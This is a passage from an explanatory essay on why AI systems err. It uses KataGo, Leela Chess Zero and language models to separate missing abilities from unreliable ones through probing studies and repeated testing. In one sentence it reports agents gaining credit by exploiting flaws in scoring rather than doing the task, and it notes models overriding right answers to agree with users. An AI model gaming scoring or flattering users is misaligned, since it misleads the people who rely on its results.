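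The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. They did not test the larger and stronger networks that KataGo began releasing that same month, so their results don't show how easily a new attacker could beat today's KataGo. However, attackers have beaten every defended version they were trained against.

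## Whether the system carries a sign of doubt or the right answer inside it

KataGo put its chance of winning above 99% for most of a game it lost, and chatbots state invented dates confidently. These outputs don't show what the network computed before producing them. A language model that guesses because it was rewarded for guessing may have some internal sign that it lacks the answer, while a Go program that is simply mistaken may have none. A third possibility, if first answers go unchecked, is that the network computes the right answer internally but outputs a different one.

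### How researchers look inside a network

A network transforms its input in a series of layers, each of which passes a list of numbers, called activations, to the next. A language model computes one such list for every token in every layer.

Researchers can test whether activations contain some piece of information by training a probe, which is a small separate classifier. Suppose they want to know whether a model's activations distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. They let the model answer thousands of questions, record the activations h for each answer and label the answer right or wrong. A linear probe then learns a weight for each activation, written together as w, and a constant b, so that

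p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

comes out near 1 for right answers and near 0 for wrong ones. The researchers then try the probe on new questions. They often report its AUC, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but the network may not use it. In KataGo's gift error, for example, a probe could easily have read the forbidden moves from an early layer, yet the network's predictions did not reflect them.

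To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers change its activations and see whether the output changes. In steering, they replace the activations h with h + αd, where d is a direction that stands for some property and α sets the strength. They can also set some activations to zero, or copy them from a run on a different input. Any large enough disturbance will change the output, so a good experiment also tries changes of the same size in random directions. Even a clear effect shows only that the direction can control the output, not that the network normally uses it, especially if the change is much larger than any that occurs naturally.

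### Signals for unfamiliar names

One useful sign of doubt would mark names the model has learned little or nothing about. *Do I Know This Entity?* looked for such a sign in Gemma 2, a family of small Google models, using questions about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. The researchers counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

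They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks each list of activations down into a few active features from a large set. They compared how often each feature was active on known and unknown names, and kept the features that best separated the two across all four types of name. The feature for unknown names was active on the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and on "20 Angry Men", a film that doesn't exist. Such features were also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

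The researchers then steered the chat version of the smallest model while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined to answer almost every time. When they removed that feature's direction from the model's weights, it declined much less often. Strengthening the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but in one example it made the model invent facts about a made-up player it otherwise declined to discuss.

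These experiments are good evidence that the model uses a signal of unfamiliarity when it declines to answer. They are weaker evidence of how strongly the signal affects the model in normal use, because the changes were about twice the size of the activations. The effects were also weaker in the larger Gemma model and in a Llama model.

The result of another experiment is closer to what the grading argument predicts. The researchers left out questions that the model declined and looked for features that were active before the answer began and indicated that it would be wrong. The best one in a small Gemma chat model had an AUC of 0.73. It was also active on news text about undisclosed facts, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation. So the model sometimes answers even though its activations contain a sign of doubt. The sign is unreliable, though, because when it is used to tell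 which of two answers is wrong and which is right, it gets them backwards more than a quarter of the time.

A language model can also recognize a name without having learned the fact in question. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, features that lead to a refusal seem to be active by default when a user asks a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Several features for known names were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline instead.

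The familiar name had apparently suppressed the model's sign of doubt, so the error was partly in the signal itself. That makes it more like AlphaGo's wrong win estimate than like a student bluffing on an exam question they know they can't answer.

### Right answers that the model doesn't give

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to detect errors in versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, two small open-weight models. The probes worked best on the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUCs for one version of Mistral on three sets of questions.

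| Way of detecting errors | General knowledge | Common-sense reasoning | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest output score among the answer's tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe on the answer's tokens | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The activations evidently contain information about errors that is missing from the model's output scores and its own verdict. The third row shows that some of this information is available before the model writes its first word.

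When a probe trained on one task was tested on a different kind of task, it usually did no better than the model's output scores. Probes transferred best between tasks that needed similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that the models have several separate signals of truth instead of a general one. This is another reason to doubt Scott Alexander's claim that hallucinating models fail a kind of lie-detector test.

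The researchers also had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. For some questions, the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally gave the right one. The probe raised accuracy substantially on this and other groups of questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer, in some cases by 30 to 40 percentage points.

However, a probe that detects errors may only be detecting uncertainty, and a sign that one answer is wrong does not necessarily reveal the right one. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured how well a probe ranks different answers to the same question. It paired each right answer with each wrong one and scored the probe by the share of pairs in which the right answer ranked higher.

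One of the researchers' questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76. The example has two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Ranking answers by the model's probability of writing them puts the right answer higher in three of the eight pairs. Asking the model whether each answer is true does so in five, and the probe does so in all eight.

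Across three small models and about 1,700 questions, the probe scored an average of 40% higher than the best method based on the models' outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers sampled from a model were wrong, so the researchers added the right answer to the list. In 9% of all questions, the probe ranked this added answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

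Gekhman and colleagues say that the model knows such an answer perfectly, which is a strong way to describe a good ranking. In the bus example, the probe gave "Volvo Buses" a score of 0.47 and "Volvo" only 0.08, so it ranked both above the wrong answers without rating either as probably right. The probe also read activations that the network computed after receiving the answer as input, so the result shows that the network can recognize a right answer when given one, which is easier than producing it.

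There is some reason to take the recognition seriously. In the probe's training examples, the right answers were the model's first choices, and the wrong ones came from more random sampling. If anything, this would have trained the probe to favor answers the model gives readily over answers it never gives.

The practical benefit was small because the probe can only select from answers the model produces. Selecting the answer the probe ranked highest among 1,000 raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the right answer had always been among them, accuracy would have been 32.0%.

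### Recall in larger models

The probing studies used small models whose activations anyone can inspect. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, compared 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, using only their answers. They tested each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways.

In the first test, the model reads the article up to the point where the answer appears, then completes the sentence or answers a question about it. A fact counts as encoded if the model is right more than half the time on either task, without reasoning. In the second test, the model answers four questions without the article. Two ask for the fact directly, such as where the band Oasis played its first show, and two reverse it, such as which band first played at the Boardwalk club. The model has to be right more than half the time on all four.

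GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. The strongest models failed the second test on 26% to 34% of them without reasoning, and on 11% or 12% with it. Calderon and colleagues conclude that most factual errors by the best models are now failures to recall facts the model has stored.

The two tests have different passing standards, and this alone could create much of the gap. Suppose a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each task or question. It would pass at least one of the two encoding tasks for 99% of facts but all four questions for only 66%. Real results are not independent, but the calculation shows that the figures don't measure recall alone.

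Other patterns in the data are harder to explain this way. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of articles and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. Without reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones, though both groups were tested with the same four questions. As with the probes, models were also better at recognizing answers than producing them. They did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could pick it from a list.

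Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a reasoning model had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of the facts it had not encoded. This supports Demis Hassabis's view that a model should do more work before it answers, even when the question requires no calculation.

Such improvements may be linked to the signals that probes read. The survey of reasoning models by Hu, Gu and colleagues cites studies in which probes found information in particular layers about whether the model's answer was right. This information was closely related to whether the model revisited its reasoning.

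A language model can still invent a person's birthday without having the correct date inside it. The test draws its facts from an encyclopedia that developers are likely to include in their training data, but many private people's birthdays appear nowhere in that data.

### Errors that come with high certainty

Researchers can also look for doubt without examining the network's internals, by asking the same question several times. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and others introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and others applied to hallucinations in 2024, measures how much the answers differ in meaning. To calculate it, researchers group answers that mean the same thing, so that "3 July" and "July 3rd" count as one, estimate the probability p of each group, and average −log p over the groups. The result is zero if every answer means the same thing, and log 3, or about 1.1, if the model gives three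 different dates with equal probability.

Like answering twice and comparing the results, this would flag DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays but miss any error that the model repeats.

A model's certainty is separate from whether it has learned the right answer. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) separated hallucinations in which the model lacks the answer from those in which it has the answer but gives another. They found that the second kind was common and that different models made such errors on different questions. *HACK* (2025) adds certainty as a second dimension, since either kind of error can come with high or low certainty.

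The hardest error to explain is one that a model makes with certainty about something it has learned. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They chose questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then asked the same questions in slightly different prompts. One prompt sounded like a child asking for help with a school project. The other described two students in a test, with spelling mistakes and a statement that guessing was better than not answering.

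Some of the answers then became wrong. The researchers measured the model's certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by that token's lead over the next most likely one, and by semantic entropy. To separate wrong answers from right ones, they chose the certainty threshold that minimized the number of wrong answers above it plus the number of right answers below it. Between 10% and 40% of the hallucinations were still above the threshold.

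Those percentages apply only to errors on questions that the model could answer in another setting, and the researchers chose their prompts to provoke errors. The percentages don't measure how often such errors occur in ordinary conversations.

Random variation does not explain these hallucinations well. For Llama, with certainty measured by first-token probability, 27% of the questions that produced a high-certainty hallucination in either setting did so in both. Randomly chosen sets of hallucinations of the same size overlapped by less than 4%. The largest model was about as certain of its errors as a smaller one, and versions trained to follow instructions made more of their errors with high certainty.

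Probes are also worse at identifying errors that repeat. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict which kind of error a model would make. The AUC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions on which the model gave many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which it kept giving the same wrong answer.

These results weaken the idea that language models always know when they are guessing. That idea fits fairly well when a model gives unstable answers about an obscure person, since the variation and often the model's activations show signs of uncertainty. A stable, high-certainty error gives less warning and looks more like a delusion in Go. But in the experiment by Simhi and colleagues, the model had answered correctly under another prompt, so a gap in its training can't fully explain the error.

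### A chess network that drops the right move

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found a similar mismatch between what a chess network computes and what it outputs. They examined Leela Chess Zero, which learns from self-play as AlphaZero does and uses a single 15-layer network as both its policy network and its value network. Jenner and others had already found that this network represents future moves internally, even when it plays without a tree search.

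To see which move the network favors partway through, the researchers cancelled the contributions of all later layers and passed the remaining activations to the policy output. The moves got better with depth. In games between versions of the network stopped at different layers, the version using the input alone had a rating of 351, which is very weak, and the full network reached 2,268.

In puzzles with one clearly winning move, a middle layer of the network often favored that move but the final output did not. The researchers collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", as they call them, about 46% of which ended in checkmate. They included a puzzle only if the network gave more than 50% probability to each of the winning side's later moves once the earlier moves had been played.

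A middle layer could have found some of these moves by luck, because early layers tend to favor captures and most of the winning moves were captures or checks. The researchers tested whether the network was looking ahead. A probe predicted the winning side's next move from the activations with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that the network solved. The researchers also cut a single connection that carries information back from that later move. Among puzzles with signs of look-ahead where the right move ranked first just before the last layer, the cut removed it from first place in 29.9%. So look-ahead contributed to many of the right moves, though not necessarily all.

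In 87.3% of the puzzles where the network drops the right move, the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Its later layers increasingly favor safe play, which is sensible in most positions. When the researchers steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

Steering probably did more than uncover moves the network had already found. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network also solved about a third of those that no layer had solved before. Puzzles often reward bold moves, so a network that plays more aggressively will solve more of them even if it hadn't found the right moves earlier. Still, the experiment supports the claim that a preference for safety helps suppress the right move.

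The value network provides more direct evidence that the system could have avoided the error. In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, it rated the position after the right move higher than the position after the move that the policy network chose. Software could detect this disagreement between two outputs of the same network by trying both moves and comparing the results, which would be a very short tree search. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that Leela uses in training, it gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits.

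A simple check would clearly have corrected the network's first answer here. The error also reflects the limits of learning from experience, because such positions probably never came up in training and the network applied a preference that suits more ordinary ones. The grading argument does not explain this error, since the network had no option to abstain and the search that trained it would have favored the right move.

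Sandmann and colleagues cite studies of related behavior in language models. Researchers could read the right answer from a model's middle layers, but later layers replaced it because the prompt contained false examples or because the model tended to agree with the user. Hu and colleagues' questions about scientists may be another case, since the models often had the decisive facts and still chose the wrong person. But that test looked only at answers, so it can't show whether the right name was ever the leading candidate inside the network.

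In the chess puzzles, the policy network chose badly, but the value network usually rated the better of the two moves higher. The likeness is weaker in game 4 against Lee Sedol, where AlphaGo's value network was itself wrong after move 79, so comparing the two networks' outputs might not have helped.

### Win estimates and hidden doubt in Go

To test whether a Go program's win estimates are calibrated, one could collect many positions that it rates at about 70%, play them out and count the wins. A quick check is to compare the average squared error with the error expected from calibrated estimates. If v is the estimate on a scale from −1 to 1, the expected squared error is 1 − v². For an estimate of 99.5%, v is 0.99 and the expected error is about 0.02. In the sample of 250 games against the attacker that got KataGo to pass too early, KataGo's final estimates were at least that high, but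 it won only 1.2% of the games, so the average squared error was about 3.9.

KataGo was badly miscalibrated in that sample, but the attacker had trained to produce such positions, so the figure doesn't measure KataGo's calibration in ordinary games. Even good calibration there would not rule out delusions. If one in 100,000 of the positions rated at 99% were a certain loss, the share of wins among them would fall by only about 0.001 percentage points.

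The accuracy of a win estimate also depends on the opponent. AlphaGo's 70% estimate after move 79 could have been accurate for self-play games, if both sides would have missed the refutation, but wrong against Lee or under perfect play. Similarly, KataGo's estimates for cyclic groups would look accurate in a calibration test based on self-play if neither side attacked those groups.

The chess study does not show whether Go networks contain a hidden sign of doubt. It looked for the right move inside the network, not for a signal that the network was about to make a mistake, and it ran its causal experiments on one chess network. Haoxing Du applied a similar layer-by-layer method to Leela Zero, a Go program, in 2023, but according to Sandmann and colleagues, that work measured only how far the layers' predictions diverged.

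A comparable test for KataGo would be to train a probe to predict whether a cyclic group will survive. The examples would have to include both cyclic groups that survive and ones that are captured, or the probe could succeed just by detecting that a group is cyclic. The probe would also have to work on a variation of the attack it had not seen, since KataGo's own defenses often failed on new variations and probes for language models transfer poorly between tasks.

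If such a probe worked, KataGo's activations would contain information about the danger that its win estimate didn't reflect, and the error would resemble those in the forgotten chess puzzles. If the probe failed, the network might never have computed the danger, or it might represent it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

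## How to tell a missing ability from an unreliable one

Most people who test an AI system can see only its answers, not its activations. They can't tell from one wrong answer whether the system lacks the ability or has it but failed to use it that time. They can learn more by running the system again, but what they learn depends on what they repeat and how they count the results.

### Two systems with the same score

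Suppose system A always solves the same six of ten tasks and never solves the other four. Each time system B attempts one of the ten tasks, it has a 60% chance of solving it, regardless of what happened on earlier attempts. Both systems try every task five times.

| Measure | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of at least one success in five tries | 60% | 99% |
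| Chance of five successes in five tries | 60% | 8% |
| Consistency score | 1 | 0.04 |

The chances are averages over the ten tasks. B's are 1 − 0.4⁵ and 0.6⁵. The consistency score comes from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). For a single task it is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 0 if the system succeeds half the time and 1 if it always or never succeeds, so a system that fails at everything gets a perfect score.

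A lacks the ability to do four of the ten tasks, so it needs new knowledge or a new method for them. B can already do all ten, but unreliably, so a user who can easily check its work only has to run it until it succeeds. If nobody can check the work, A is easier to use, because people can learn which six tasks to give it.

A benchmark that runs each task once and reports the average can't distinguish the two systems. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, write that average accuracy measures a system's capability but not its reliability. In the example, it doesn't measure capability accurately either, since B can do four tasks that A can't.

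Real systems lack some abilities and are unreliable at others. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks and always failed at another third. On the rest, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

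### Repeating the identical input

METR runs each task six times. A system with a 10% chance of success on a task fails all six runs about 53% of the time, so GPT-5 may have been able to do some of the tasks it always failed.

We can use the same arithmetic to judge how much a run of failures proves. If a system fails all n independent tries, the highest success rate that would produce this result at least 5% of the time is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). That is 39% for six failures, 26% for ten and 3% for a hundred. DeepSeek-V3's ten wrong counts of the Ds in DEEPSEEK are therefore compatible with a success rate as high as 26%.

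Rare failures are just as easy to miss. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment that sent language models each prompt 100 times with the same settings. The estimated failure rate was near zero after a few runs and stabilized only after a moderate number. A failure that occurs in 2% of runs has about a 90% chance of not appearing in five runs, and about a 13% chance of not appearing in 100.

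Too few runs also make an erratic system look steadier than it is. System B's true consistency score is 0.04, but in five runs it will sometimes succeed four or five times by luck. If researchers calculate the score from five runs per task, B's score will average about 0.23.

A system may fail a task on every run because the task itself contains an error. When Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on τ-bench, a simulation of airline customer service, they left out 24 of its 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that solves the task correctly will be marked wrong every time and will appear to lack the ability.

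The system may also misread the task in the same way each time. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) examines repeated runs of four models on 50 programming tasks. Claude consistently solved 27 tasks, while Llama 4 and GPT-5 consistently failed 33 and 19, respectively. When a model failed consistently, its runs tended to produce the same wrong fix. On seven tasks, at least three of the four models failed, apparently because they misinterpreted the task in the same way. A model that misreads a request may still be able to write the program the user wanted, but running the same request again won't reveal this.

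### Rewording the question

If a rewording turns repeated failure into repeated success, the system had the ability and the original wording did not bring it out. Changing the prompt can also make a system fail at something it can do. Simhi and colleagues changed the text around questions that models could answer correctly, and the models gave wrong answers. Failure across many rewordings is better evidence of a missing ability, though the next rewording might still succeed.

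*MortarBench* (2026), a test for agents that process mortgage applications, pairs each question and answer with two sets of documents. After an error on the first set, an error on the second was more likely by a factor of 10.7 for Gemini, 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 3.0 for Mistral. *MortarBench* attributes the overwhelming majority of errors to false beliefs rather than random variation.

These ratios are weaker evidence than they seem, because random errors can produce them too. Suppose a model has a 50% error rate on a tenth of the questions and a 1% error rate on the rest. It has no fixed false beliefs, yet it is about 12 times as likely to get the second version of a question wrong if it got the first wrong than if it got the first right. This is because most errors on the first version fall on the hard questions, where the model has a 50% chance of failing again. Researchers would have to run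 each question many times to distinguish random errors from a false belief.

Changing the input can also expose errors when nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) tests the chess program Leela Chess Zero this way. In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who is winning. Similarly, if a player has only one legal move, the position should be worth the same before and after it. If the program's two estimates differ, at least one must be wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

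Leela rated each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win) after searching 400 positions. The researchers made the program deterministic, so none of the differences came from random variation between runs.

| Change that should not matter | Positions tested | Estimates differ by more than 0.1 | Estimates differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 6.1% | 0.09% |
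| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Playing the only legal move | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.07% | under 0.01% |

Large differences were rare but could decide a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move that allowed White to force checkmate. After the move was played, Leela's estimate fell to 0%. Searching eight times as much reduced the number of failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6. An algorithm that looked for bad positions found up to nine times as many large differences as random sampling did.

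Fluri and colleagues also asked GPT-4, now long out of date, to forecast future events. When they reworded the questions, its forecasts differed by more than 20 percentage points on 12.5% of them. Any experiment with rewording needs a control for chance, so they also asked questions four times in identical words. Random variation accounted for less than a fifth of the large differences, so most of them came from the wording.

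Passing such checks proves little. A model that gives the same wrong birthday in every wording is perfectly consistent.

### Allowing more computation

Giving a system more computation can show that it can overcome an earlier failure, as KataGo did in some positions with cyclic groups. If the system still fails, we learn only that this amount of extra computation didn't help. A long enough search would always find the right move in Go, but a chatbot can't work out a birthday it never learned, however long it reasons.

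### Giving a hint or a tool

A well-chosen hint can show which part of a task a system can't do. If a model fails a physics problem but solves it when given the formula, it could do everything except recall the formula. But a hint also makes guessing easier. Someone who learns that a birthday is in October has a 1 in 31 chance of guessing the date instead of 1 in 365, so accuracy of 1 in 31 after the hint isn't evidence of knowledge. If the hint contains the whole answer, a correct response shows only that the system can read the hint.

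Tools narrow down the fault in a similar way. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) collects evidence on which errors particular tools remove. A Python interpreter removes mistakes in carrying out a calculation, and software that restricts the model's output to a fixed format removes formatting errors. The paper also cites DebugBench, a 2024 test of how well models repair faulty programs. Letting the models run the programs helped them fix syntax and reference errors, but not logic errors.

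If giving a model a calculator eliminates its mistakes, the model had probably set up the problem correctly and gone wrong in the arithmetic. But this doesn't show whether the model can do the arithmetic alone, since it may have got the same sum right on some attempts without the calculator.

### Looking for the right answer among the attempts

If a system gives the right answer more often than chance would explain, it has at least some of the ability. A single success is weaker evidence when the answer is easy to guess. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guesser finds the right answer at least once in five tries about 76% of the time. Nobody writes a long working program by chance, so even one genuine success in a hundred tries is strong evidence. Agents sometimes get credit by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, so METR has people review suspicious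 runs.

A model's failure to give the right answer is weaker evidence about its ability than a right answer would be. Gekhman and colleagues found questions for which a probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

Researchers can also compare the steps that lead to success and failure. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) does this for agents from 11 model families. Successful runs of a task tended to use tools in a similar way, even across different models. When an agent always failed a task, it consistently took a wrong path. Paths varied most on tasks with mixed results, where failing runs drifted gradually from the usual path rather than going wrong through one early mistake. The paper suggests that steering agents back to the usual path would help most on these tasks, but it assumes that the differences between runs are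 purely random.

### Two traps

DeepSeek-V3 gave a different wrong birthday in each of three runs. This variation doesn't show whether the model can recall the right date, so we need to count how often that date comes up over many runs. A model that recalls the date 30% of the time would still be wrong in all three runs about a third of the time. In 100 runs, however, it would give the right date about 30 times, while a model that picks dates at random would probably never give it.

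Even a high count of correct answers can be misleading, because a model may favor certain dates, such as 1 January, whoever the question is about. It would then seem to know the birthday of anyone born on those dates. To rule this out, researchers can check how often the model gives the same date for other people.

In Go, it is easier to make the opposite mistake and take a missing ability for an unreliable one. Suppose a program always misplays a certain kind of position, which arises in one of every five games. Spectators see a program that wins most of the time and occasionally loses, much like system B. But each game gives the program a new input. If they set up the misplayed position again and let the program choose its move a hundred times, it would go wrong every time. For that position, the program is like system A on one of the four tasks it never solves.

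David Silver's forecast that AlphaGo would have a delusion in about one game in five is consistent with two explanations. AlphaGo could have had fixed gaps that opponents reached about that often, or it could have had occasional lapses in positions it usually handled well. Only repeated runs from the same positions can distinguish the two, so a collection of misjudged positions is more informative than a record of wins and losses.

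Chatbot users can make the same mistake. Someone who asks different questions every day will find that the chatbot is sometimes wrong, even if it would answer each question the same way every time.

### Systematic and random error

Statisticians have long split errors into a systematic part, called bias, and a random part, called variance. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this to repeated answers from one model. Let y be a list with 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other option, let f be the probabilities that the model gives the options on one attempt, and let f̄ be the average of f over many attempts. One version of the split, which uses squared distances, is

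average of |y − f|² = |y − f̄|² + average of |f − f̄|².

The first term on the right is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Hägele and colleagues call the variance's share of the total "error-incoherence". It is zero if the model always gives the same wrong answer.

Variance's share of the error does not separate missing abilities from unreliable ones. Suppose a model commits fully to one answer each time, giving the right answer on 60% of attempts and the same wrong answer on the rest. Its squared bias is 0.32 and its variance is 0.48, so variance makes up 60% of the error. For a model that picks birthdays at random, bias and variance are equal, so the share is 50%. The shares are close even though the first model is usually right and the second only guesses.

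Hägele and colleagues took at least 30 samples per question from Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the random share of their errors became. This is partly because hard questions take longer. But even on the same question, attempts of above-average length were less consistent than shorter ones, with little difference in accuracy. Among Qwen3 models, the larger ones' errors were less random on easy questions and more random on the hardest ones, though the data were noisy. For the multiple-choice tests, the researchers also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so some of the "random" error there was a response to changes in the input.

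These results and those from *MortarBench*, where errors tended to recur, can both hold, because an error can recur more often than average and still vary from run to run, as with the coin-toss questions. How often errors recur also depends on the task, so no single figure describes language models in general.

The split helps predict which errors repetition can fix. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers from several attempts by o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts and the bias stayed the same. Majority voting has a similar effect. If the tasks in the worked example were yes-or-no questions, a vote over five attempts would raise system B's success rate from 60% to 68%, and a vote over 101 attempts would raise it to about 98%. System A would stay at 60%. On questions that a system gets right only 40% of the time, a vote over five attempts would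 lower its success rate to 32%.

### How reliable agents are

Rabanser and colleagues measured the reliability of agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used the 26 sound tasks from τ-bench and 165 tasks from GAIA, which require web searches, work with files and several steps of reasoning.

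Each agent attempted every task five times, and where the software allowed it, the researchers turned off the random sampling of tokens. They then reworded each task in five ways, made some tools fail and changed the format of the data. They also asked the agents to rate their confidence after each task.

The researchers computed twelve metrics in four groups:

| Group | What the metrics compare |
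|---|---|
| Consistency | Results, types of action, order of actions and costs across identical runs |
| Robustness | Success with and without tool failures, format changes and rewording |
| Predictability | Stated confidence and actual success |
| Safety | How often agents break rules, and how much harm this could do |

Over about two years of releases, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only a little, and on GAIA hardly at all. All the models had inconsistent results, so agents that could solve a task often failed when they repeated it. They tended to choose the same types of action each time but in a different order. Most handled broken tools well, but some did noticeably worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions.

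Recent models were clearly better calibrated than earlier ones. On τ-bench, but not on GAIA, they were also better at telling which tasks they had failed. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify which tasks it failed.

The overall reliability score reflects repeated success less than its name implies. It averages consistency, robustness and predictability, and getting the same result again counts for only a third of the consistency part, or a ninth of the whole. An agent can also get consistent results by failing every time, which is probably why some models were more consistent on GAIA's hardest tasks.

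Rabanser and colleagues respond to the objection that models will become reliable without separate work as they improve. A model that always succeeds is consistent, but they point out that today's agents are far from always succeeding, and that developers keep moving to harder benchmarks.

METR measures progress by the length of tasks that agents can complete. It times human experts on software tasks and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the task lengths at which the predicted chance of success is 50% and 80%. For GPT-5, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*.

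If the same curve held for very short tasks, GPT-5's 99% horizon would be about 30 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because they would require many more very short tasks and would depend heavily on the method of analysis. Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that, among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly harder for AI models than shorter ones, so a single smooth curve fits short tasks poorly.

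The gap between the two horizons doesn't measure how erratic an agent is. An agent that always gives the same result on each task, like system A, would also have a shorter horizon at 80% if it could do a smaller share of the long tasks than of the short ones. METR's finding that GPT-5 had mixed results on about a third of tasks near its 50% horizon is more direct evidence of unreliability.

Newer models can do much longer tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR has few tasks left that the best models fail. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,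 Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities as increasingly hard to measure.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the figures for individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) accounted for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. The horizon's doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

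Agents do less well on everyday work. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI and Google have published data on the tasks their staff give to AI. At 80% success, the horizons that forecasters extrapolate from METR's results are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Both measurements may be right, because METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike much of the work inside a company.

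### AlphaGo's steady play and agents that succeed "sometimes"

In the January 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, Ioannis Antonoglou called AlphaGo and its successors "insanely robust and reliable" and contrasted them with agents that run on language models. AlphaGo Master, a later version of AlphaGo, won all 60 of its online matches against people. He said of the agents, "Sometimes they get it, sometimes they don't." An impressive result might come once in two attempts, or once in ten.

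The 60 wins are strong evidence of steady play. If a game lasts 150 moves, Master made about 75 of them. With even a 1 in 1,000 chance of a losing mistake on each move, it would have had about a 1% chance of winning all 60 games. An agent that has to get dozens of steps right needs similar steadiness. Rabanser and colleagues' results support Antonoglou's view that agents don't have it.

A winning streak can't rule out fixed gaps in a system's ability, because its opponents may never have exposed one. KataGo had a strong record before the cyclic attack revealed such a gap.

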